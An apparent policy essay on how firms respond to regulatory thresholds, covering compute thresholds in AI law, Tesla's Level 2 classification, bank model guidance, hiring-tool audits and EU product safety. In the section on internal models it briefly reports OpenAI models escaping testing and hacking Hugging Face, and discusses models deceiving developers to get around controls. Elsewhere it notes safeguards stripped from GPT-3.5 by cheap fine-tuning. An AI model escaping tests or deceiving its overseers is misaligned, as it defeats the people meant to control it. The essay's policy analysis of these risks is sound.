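In Japan, heavier cars had easier fuel-economy targets. The targets changed in steps, so adding a little weight could move a car into an easier bracket. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used ten years of data covering two changes in the rules. They found that car weights clustered at the points where the target eased, whereas without the steps the number of cars at each weight would be expected to vary smoothly. Their earlier draft put 10% of vehicles at those points. It also estimated that the added weight had a social cost of $1,525 per affected car, because heavier cars do more harm in a crash.

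French firms have a similar reason to stay small, because many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied firms from 1995 to 2007 and modelled how large they would have grown without those laws. They estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Some of the bunching just below 50 employees may exist only on paper, since a firm can report 49 workers and employ 52.

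The Community Reinvestment Act encourages American banks to lend in poorer neighbourhoods, and a 1995 reform gave banks with less than $250 million in assets a lighter examination. *Strategically Staying Small* (Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra, 2022) found that banks near the threshold then grew more slowly and rejected more loan applications in the areas the law was meant to help, and that other banks didn't make up the difference. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that banks clustered just below the threshold from 1996 to 2004 but not from 1986 to 1993, which points strongly to the reform as the cause.

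Firms also tend to overstate what a rule costs them. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) estimated the cost of the Dodd-Frank Act's asset thresholds from how banks bunched below them. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the cost was about 0.52% of annual profits, much less than most surveys had suggested.

Ito and Sallee call rules like Japan's attribute-based, because compliance depends on a feature other than the one the rule targets. Compute thresholds are also attribute-based. Legislators worry about what a model can do, but they count training operations because capability is harder to measure.

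### The thresholds in AI law

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform to train a model. The main laws set these limits:

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | None | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in the previous year, for most duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks |
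| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Similar, with faster incident reports |

Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law as well, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A company above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must still publish a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a large company can't fall below the revenue threshold by putting its model in a subsidiary.

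California's legislators deliberately left some models out. An analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) says that they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold to address opponents' concerns. But the Act states that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

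Revenue can understate a developer's resources, though. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. If such a company trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, most of SB 53 would not apply to it until the year after its annual revenue passed $500 million.

New York's original bill had no revenue test. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), brought the state into line with California. It also exempts accredited colleges doing academic research. In both states, companies that only build products on other developers' models aren't frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains this for New York.

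### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers can estimate the compute for a model's main training run with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

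DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released a model called V3 in December 2024. It used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. The same calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, over the EU threshold. Yet V3 beat Llama 3.1 on most standard tests. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. On several mathematics and coding tests, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available.

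Both models are old now, but they show that compute can be a poor measure of relative capability when one developer trains more efficiently than another. The problem also grows as training methods improve. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53's narrow scope but warns that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take only 10²⁵ in about four and a half years.

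The rule of six also leaves out some of the computation used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers' software scores the results. Generating the attempts alone takes a lot of computation. SB 53 counts this computation, but an outsider can't calculate it from a model's size and training data. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) also describe a hardware-based method, which starts from the chips a developer used and how long they ran.

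### When a company modifies someone else's model

The EU has a separate test for companies that modify another developer's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that such a company becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original model did. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the company can't find out or estimate the original training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to Freshfields.

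The rule exempts thousands of businesses that make small adjustments. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, typically uses less than 1% of the original computation. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, notes that the Commission expected few modifications at the time to reach a third of that original amount.

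But the allowance grows with the amount of computation used to train the original model. If that training took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, another company could use almost 3 × 10²⁵ to modify the model without reaching the one-third threshold. That is nearly three times the amount that puts a newly trained model in the EU's strictest class. The original developer doesn't get this allowance, because its later training counts as part of the same model's life cycle (Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025)).

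Even a modification that uses very little compute can be dangerous. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The guidelines leave some room to judge modifications case by case, but a test based on compute would miss one this small.

### Smaller models and longer answers

Distillation is another way to get a capable model with less training. A developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, to train several smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests.

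Under SB 53, a model's total computation includes what was used for the original training run and for any changes the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model." A student model trained from scratch on a teacher model's outputs isn't obviously a changed version of the teacher, so the computation used to train the teacher may not count. The AI Act's preamble includes the computation used to generate synthetic data, but that can be far less than was used to train the teacher.

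The New York State Senate's original bill covered any model made by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model," regardless of how much compute its own training used. The final version left distilled models out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so legislators chose to leave this gap. This matters less when a large developer distils its own model, because the developer has already had to assess the original. A different company that copies the original model's abilities through the developer's public service may have assessed nothing.

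A developer can also put the computation into answering questions instead of training. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of independent attempts, and the user can check each answer. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

This works well for hacking, because an attacker can see immediately whether an attempt succeeded, but less well for biological weapons, where checking an answer takes laboratory work.

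*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that repeated attempts and longer reasoning could let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶. The hundredfold difference is illustrative, not measured. The paper has stronger support for its finding that every threshold regime it compared counts training compute and none imposes duties based on inference, the computation a model uses when it answers.

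*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests combining training and inference compute by adding their logarithms, with a weight on each. If the weights were equal, a model with a hundredth of the training compute would get the same score by using a hundred times the computation per answer. This score would be a problem as a legal trigger because users often choose how long a model works on a question, so the same model could be above the threshold at one setting and below it at another. Its developer couldn't know before training whether the rules would apply. Someone also has to pay for the extra computation every time, which makes misuse more expensive.

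### Models trained on DNA

Specialised biological models can fall outside the rules however much computation they use. SB 53 covers only foundation models, which must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model trained on DNA to generate DNA sequences probably doesn't qualify. The EU's guidelines also tie general-purpose status to abilities such as generating language, or generating images or video from text.

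Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the rule of six, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, so it would have been below every threshold in the table anyway. Later that year, researchers used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses don't infect people, and Evo's developers had voluntarily excluded viruses that do from the training data.

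President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Evo 2 would have exceeded it about twentyfold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that focused on large models, and warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which does not cover those smaller models.

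### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may use a powerful model to write code or run experiments, for example, for months before selling it. Under SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so the public transparency report isn't due until the developer does so. The AI Act's preamble similarly leaves out a model that its developer uses for purely internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

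Some of California's rules apply even when a model is used internally. A large developer must manage the catastrophic risks from that use and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of them every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. New York also requires summaries, but its regulator has to agree to the schedule. Both states keep the summaries confidential, and neither requires them from a frontier developer below the revenue threshold.

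In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, after its models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The episode also shows a weakness in the law's duty to report "critical safety incidents". Most kinds of incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The other kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. A break-in that injures nobody might meet that definition, but a lawyer could easily argue that it doesn't.

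### Has anyone stayed below a threshold on purpose?

None of these examples shows a developer choosing a smaller training run to avoid regulation. DeepSeek released V3 before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and American export controls on chips had already given it a strong reason to use less computing power. Distillation also makes a model cheaper to run, so a developer would want to do it even if there were no threshold.

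The methods that exposed Japanese carmakers won't help much with AI models. They detect bunching near a threshold across thousands of cars or banks, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above 10²⁶ operations. Many developers also don't publish their training compute, so even a cluster just below the threshold might go unnoticed.

Developers currently have little incentive to game the American thresholds. SB 53 mostly requires assessments and documents, which cost little compared with a frontier training run, and a developer that cuts training short to stay under a threshold may end up with a worse product than its rivals. Penalties are also low. New York's amendment to the RAISE Act cut the maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with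 California*.

In November 2026 California published recommendations for independent testing throughout training and deployment, and for a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). If those duties applied only above a compute threshold, developers would gain much more than they do now by staying below it. The recommendations partly avoid this problem by proposing baseline standards for all AI companies.

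### Who can bring a smaller model into the rules?

The European Commission can designate a powerful general-purpose model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It can consider the model's number of parameters, the size of its data set and the kinds of input and output it handles, among other factors (Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*). The Act's criteria also include test results and numbers of users, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it shouldn't be classified as having systemic risk.

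The Commission could designate an efficient model like R1 as subject to the strictest rules despite its modest training compute. But it can designate only general-purpose models, which probably excludes Evo 2, and it has to find out about a model first.

Neither California's nor New York's law lets regulators designate an individual model. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature would have to pass any change. The department accepted public comments until June 2026 (California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). New York's regulator has broader power than California's department. It can write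 rules to implement the law and consider extra reporting requirements, but the 10²⁶ threshold is set in the statute.

Designation makes the law less predictable, because a developer may learn only after training that stricter duties apply. SB 53 directs the department to prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, treats which companies the law should cover as one of the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

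### The case for counting operations

A developer has to plan its training compute in advance because it must reserve the chips. But it can't fully test a model's abilities until the model exists, and by then staff may be using it or someone may have stolen it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* criticizes training compute as a proxy for capability, but still calls it a reasonable one because regulators can measure and detect it and few companies make the chips.

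A high threshold also exempts small developers. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training with 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, which few start-ups can afford, while 10²⁵ costs about $14 million, which many can. The investor David Sacks raised roughly this concern in October 2026 about a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic wrote. He complained that its threshold of 10²⁵ would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more small companies each year, even as more efficient training lets some capable models stay below it.

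The researcher Sara Hooker has called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk," as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes. That criticism is strongest when a threshold is the only test. Choosing the right threshold matters much less if a regulator uses compute to decide which models to examine first and can still designate a smaller model when tests show it is dangerous. Some researchers would instead regulate the largest developers as firms, whatever the size of each model.

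## How is AI in cars, finance and hiring classified in practice?

Regulators have been classifying AI in cars, banks and recruitment for years, whereas they have had little time to see how developers respond to compute thresholds. In cars and hiring, the classification depends mostly on how much of the work a person still does, while American bank regulators based theirs on the type of software.

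### Six levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into levels in a standard called J3016.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or steps in briefly, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds to hazards |
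| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and reaches a safe stop if something fails | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | The same, wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

California's rules for autonomous vehicles start at Level 3. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy such a vehicle on public roads, and must report on its performance. State law excludes driver-assistance systems that can't drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator," so a Level 2 system needs no permit.

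This exemption was deliberate, and it makes sense for lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control, which do a limited job while the driver stays busy. It makes less sense as the software improves, because people who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop watching it. California draws its boundary between Level 2 and Level 3, but Koopman (2023), in testimony to Congress, grouped them together because a system at either level may depend on a human driver.

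A car's automation level also affects who is blamed for a crash. JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) describes two crashes in which automation was controlling the steering, speed and brakes. Prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel in both cases.

### Tesla's Level 2

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can follow a route through city streets, change lanes and stop at lights. The company treats it as Level 2 because the driver must watch the road at all times. In 2020, Tesla began giving a test version, FSD Beta, to selected customers.

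Widen and Koopman (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, argued that the beta was really Level 3 or 4. They relied on a J3016 rule that a feature's level depends on its "production design intent," meaning what the maker wants the finished product to do, so a prototype of a Level 4 car is Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021), a shorter version of the argument, cites Tesla's website, which described a system designed to complete trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat."

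Tesla had made a more modest claim to the DMV in a November 2020 letter, writing that the feature "continues to firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability." Widen and Koopman objected that this described what the software could do at the time, not what Tesla was trying to build. They concluded that a company shouldn't escape regulation by choosing its own label.

They seem right about the standard, but their argument also shows why design intent is a weak basis for deciding whether a safety law applies. They could infer Tesla's intent only because Tesla advertised it. The same prototype would be much harder to classify if its maker had said less about its plans.

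Smith (2021), a law professor, reached a similar conclusion from California's statute. Every prototype needs monitoring, so if cars that need monitoring didn't count as autonomous, the state's permit for testing autonomous cars with a driver would apply to no cars. In 2016, Uber put self-driving prototypes on San Francisco's streets without a permit, on the grounds that cars needing monitoring weren't autonomous. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations within about a week, and Uber later got a permit. The department didn't treat Tesla the same way, although Tesla was relying on its customers to monitor its cars, while Uber had used trained operators in a handful of cars.

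Tesla also carries paying passengers in California, in a service it calls "Robotaxi." In a January 2026 filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission, Tesla (2026) said that every ride had a safety driver in the driver's seat and used FSD at Level 2. Tesla ran the service under a charter permit, the kind limousine companies hold. Gizmodo reported that Tesla therefore didn't have to give the commission the data that Waymo and Zoox must provide on miles travelled, passenger numbers and cars stuck for more than two minutes.

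Waymo asked the commission to extend its quarterly reports to Level 2 ride services. Tesla (2025) opposed this, arguing that the reports would confuse two different technologies, produce data of little value and discourage companies from using a system that prevents crashes. Citing its own figure, Tesla claimed that drivers are seven times less likely to have an accident with FSD engaged, but that figure measures the software and an attentive driver together. The data Waymo wants from Tesla would help to show whether FSD is that safe.

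### Changing the name

The DMV eventually acted against Tesla, but over its advertising. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Its evidence included the website sentence that Widen and Koopman had quoted as proof that Tesla was building a Level 4 car. The DMV read that sentence as a false claim that Tesla already had one. Both readings can be right, since a company can intend to build a self-driving car without having built one yet.

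The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars, but the DMV instead gave the company 60 days to fix its wording. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla kept its licences by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. It had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)." Tesla still sued in February 2026 to overturn the finding, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

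Adding "Supervised" to FSD's name gives buyers a more honest description, which matters if it persuades them to watch the road. But the change brings no extra testing to protect pedestrians, and it strengthens Tesla's claim to be outside the testing rules by making FSD look more like an ordinary Level 2 product.

Customers who sued over Tesla's claim that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving have had less success. On October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that they couldn't sue as a class because they couldn't show that every buyer had seen the claim. The court didn't decide whether the claim was false (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The customers have asked the full court to reconsider (Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

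California's newer rules give the DMV a better way to challenge a manufacturer's label. The proposed rules defined an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive unmonitored or is "designed with the goal" of doing so (California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025)). California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* adds that the department may use demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage to classify a vehicle. The state approved the rules on April 28, 2026 (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). The DMV doesn't seem to have used them to reclassify FSD yet.

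Whether Tesla is exploiting the Level 2 classification to avoid stricter rules is harder to judge than its critics suggest. Staying at Level 2 is a real disadvantage for Tesla, since its customers can't legally stop watching the road. But Tesla has also had customers try out an unfinished driving system on public roads for years. As JURIST noted in 2021, Tesla held a California permit to test autonomous cars with a driver, but only a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees may do that testing. By classifying FSD as Level 2, Tesla kept its customers' driving outside those rules.

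### What federal regulators can see

Cars with a Level 2 label remain under federal oversight. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects in any car, and it requires reports of serious crashes involving Level 2 systems. In October 2025, it opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with FSD after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, Xinhua reported.

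The public sees much less. Popa describes two deaths involving Teslas that had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged (*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, 2026). Tesla had redacted the reasons from the federal reports. In November, Hill and Parkinson found further deaths in similarly redacted records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). A report that a system was engaged doesn't show that it caused the crash, and outsiders can't tell whether it did when the explanation is redacted.

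Tesla's Cybercab raises the question of which safety standards apply to a car with no human driver. It has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and it began carrying passengers commercially in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, many of which regulators wrote for cars with a human driver. NHTSA opened an audit the day the service began. It will examine how far Tesla's certification relied on deciding that some standards didn't apply, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Such decisions may be justified, because a mirror is of little use to a car with no driver. But a standard for brake pedals also protects people in the road, so someone has to check that the car protects them in another way.

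A month later the agency began reviewing a petition that alleged robotaxis were speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes the robotaxis, some of them Model Ys, as using an "Automated Driving System," the term for Level 3 and above. A Model Y can therefore be in either class, depending on its software and whether Tesla relies on a person to supervise it.

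### Banks and the AI their guidance leaves out

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, spot fraud and estimate losses. From 2011, American regulators expected them to manage these models under guidance called SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, which excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves).

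The exclusion is in a footnote to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The only reason given is that the excluded models "are novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers other AI, so it applies to a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants but not to a language model that reads the same applications and recommends whom to reject.

SR 26-2 describes good practice for the models it covers. A bank should test a model before relying on it, have independent experts challenge it, compare its predictions with later outcomes and monitor it for declining performance. Much of this applies even to a model bought from a vendor that won't reveal the code. These practices would all be useful for a language model too, though some methods would need to change because a written recommendation is harder to score than a predicted default rate.

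SR 26-2 isn't binding even on the models it covers, which makes the exclusion less important. The regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, and they expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank would therefore gain little by replacing a conventional model with a generative one to avoid the guidance, so C in the earlier model is small.

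Regulators can still act against a bank for breaking the law, or for unsafe practices that result from managing its models badly. According to the footnote, banks should use their own risk management to choose controls for the excluded tools. A lender that turns someone down must also give reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered," whatever software it used. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, note that the consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on AI and credit denials in 2025, but the rule itself remained in force.

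That rule can be hard to follow when several AI agents share a decision. Guda and colleagues, all consultants, helped a lender automate its identity checks. An internal audit found that the system had been using an out-of-date policy and asking customers for proof they no longer needed to give. It also found records of the agents' actions that nobody could match to individual cases. A lender that couldn't match those records to cases couldn't be sure it was giving rejected applicants the true reason.

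Bankers disagree about what the footnote means. One commentary in American Banker objects that it leaves them to sort out agentic AI on their own. Another in the same paper replies that the regulators left the technology out because it changes too fast for any fixed framework, not because banks can stop governing it. The second reading fits the text better, but banks still lack guidance on what to do. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones. The regulators chose this exemption and seem to regard it as temporary, like the one Congress gave to older high-risk medical devices in 1976.

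### Is a chatbot an investment adviser?

SR 26-2 concerns firms that regulators already supervise, which may not include the company whose general assistant helped the man choose a pension fund.

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, even if they don't call themselves an adviser. Under guidance the SEC's staff issued in 1987, a company can meet that definition by regularly recommending specific investments, and customers don't have to pay separately for the advice. On that reading, a company that charges $20 a month for an AI assistant that often recommends particular funds could be an adviser.

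The company's best defence may be the Act's exclusion for publishers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the exclusion protected investment newsletters as long as their advice stayed impersonal. An assistant that lists the features of index funds resembles a newsletter, but one that asks for the man's age, savings and retirement date before picking a fund looks much more like an adviser. The company could still argue that it sells a general tool and that the user chose to use it for investing. No American court seems to have decided the question.

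American financial regulators have mostly addressed AI use by firms already classified as brokers or advisers. In 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest when these firms use predictive software, but it withdrew them in June 2025. In 2024 FINRA, which oversees brokers, reminded its members that its rules apply when they use generative AI. Neither the proposal nor the reminder covered AI companies outside those categories.

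In Britain, advising someone on the merits of buying a particular investment normally requires authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Since 2018, most authorised firms have needed permission to advise only if they make a personal recommendation, meaning one that they present as suitable for the customer or base on the customer's circumstances. The wider definition still applies to unauthorised firms, so an AI company could need authorisation for advice that a bank may give more freely, although the company could argue that it isn't in the business of giving advice.

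The FCA has warned consumers about general-purpose AI tools but hasn't resolved whether the companies that provide them should be authorised. In November 2025 the consumer group Which? asked several AI tools how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The limit was £20,000, and ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the mistake. The FCA responded that, unlike customers of authorised firms, people who rely on general-purpose AI tools can't use the financial ombudsman or the compensation scheme. In January 2026 the FCA began a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance.

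An authorised adviser has to check that a recommendation suits the client, which takes time and makes advice too expensive for many people with small savings. A free explanation of pension charges from an AI assistant may well leave them better off, but the argument that they benefit is weaker when the assistant picks the fund.

### New York's hiring law and the weight of a score

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation, but only if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for race and sex bias within the year before its use, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

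The man with forty CVs would find this law harder to avoid than the EU's AI Act, because it doesn't matter what the assistant's maker intended. But the city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. An employer meets the test only if it:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people

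The law applies if an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview and work experience 30% each. If the employer changes the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for the interview and 33% for experience, the law probably doesn't apply, although the score can still decide who gets the job. The employer can make that change in a spreadsheet, and no outsider would see it. An employer that lets the tool reject people before anyone reads their applications is relying on the output alone, so the law would still apply if it reweighted the later stages.

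Lucas Wright and colleagues studied the law's early effects in *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

These counts don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs didn't influence hiring decisions enough to be covered. Some may have ignored the law, or posted the audit where the students didn't find it. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, because the employer first decides whether the law covers it and doesn't have to publish its reasons. The researchers called this "null compliance." The study is good evidence that applicants rarely see an audit, but it can't measure how often employers avoid the law.

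The published audits were also suspiciously favourable. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the published audits reported ratios above that. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that gets a bad result also has a reason to drop the tool, or to decide that the law doesn't cover it, before publishing anything.

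The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, examined enforcement in a December 2025 report. The city's consumer agency had received only two complaints about these tools in two years, and operators at the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one breach, but the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. This is stronger evidence of non-compliance than the student study, though the sample is small and employers might be able to explain some of the possible breaches.

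### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was broader, covering systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. An output could count as a substantial factor if it helped with the decision and could change the result, even if other criteria mattered more. The act would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and employers to also assess their systems' effects.

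Businesses objected to the cost and to the vague definition. Legislators first moved the start date from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the impact assessments and focuses on requirements to tell people when automated technology is involved, explain decisions that go against them, and let them correct errors and ask for human review.

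Colorado's replacement law applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision. That still appears wider than New York's test, since a score worth a third of the total would probably count. Colorado kept the class of covered systems broad but reduced companies' duties, so an employer there has less to gain from adjusting the score's weight to fall outside the law.

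## Which rules have closed classification gaps in other fields?

Colorado cut companies' duties, but lawmakers in other fields have kept the duties and changed how a product becomes subject to them. Some of these changes were made decades ago, so there is a record of how well they worked.

### A duty that covers whatever is left

A residual rule applies to products that no specific law covers. The EU's version is the General Product Safety Regulation, which replaced an older directive on December 13, 2024, as Eduverse's *General Product Safety Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/988)* records. According to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/988/EU general product safety*, it covers non-food products that have no harmonised safety law, as well as any risks that a product's harmonised law leaves out.

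*Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2023) requires companies to sell only safe products. A product is safe if it presents no risk, or only a minimal and acceptable one, when people use it in normal or reasonably foreseeable ways. Before launch, a manufacturer must analyse the risks and write technical documentation, but it doesn't need anyone to approve the product. It must keep the documentation for ten years in case an inspector asks for it.

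This trigger is hard to evade because it includes products that consumers are likely to use even if the maker didn't intend them to. A company couldn't escape it by calling a sloping bed a lounge seat if parents could be expected to let babies sleep in it. Under such a rule, Fisher-Price would have had to analyse the slope before launch, though it might still have decided the slope was safe because it had no research to consult.

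The older directive contained a similar duty, and the European Commission used the directive to close a gap in the rules on imported goods. In the late 2000s, people in several countries developed severe rashes from imported leather sofas and shoes. The cause was dimethylfumarate, an anti-mould chemical that suppliers had packed in sachets with the goods. EU law already stopped European manufacturers from treating goods with it, but didn't stop anyone from importing goods treated elsewhere. In March 2009 the Commission used the directive to order member states to keep these products off the market. It renewed the order until a permanent ban under REACH replaced it in 2012.

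The order closed the gap three years before the specific law did, but only after people had been hurt. This delay is probably typical, since inspectors rarely see a manufacturer's risk analysis before something goes wrong. There is little broader evidence. The EU's alert system for dangerous products recorded 4,137 alerts in 2024, but about half concerned cosmetics and toys, which have their own laws.

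"Safe" is arguably too vague a requirement for a manufacturer to design to, so the Regulation presumes that a product is safe if it meets a published European standard for the risks in question. Authorities can still act if evidence shows that the product is dangerous. A new kind of product may have no such standard, in which case its maker has to rely on things like expert opinion and reasonable consumer expectations. A product also doesn't count as dangerous merely because a safer one exists.

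The EU's General Product Safety Regulation excludes medicines, food and pesticides, so it does not cover a risky food supplement. But other laws can extend it. Springlex's *Article 11 General product safety* shows that the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, applies much of the Regulation to risks that neither the act nor another product law addresses.

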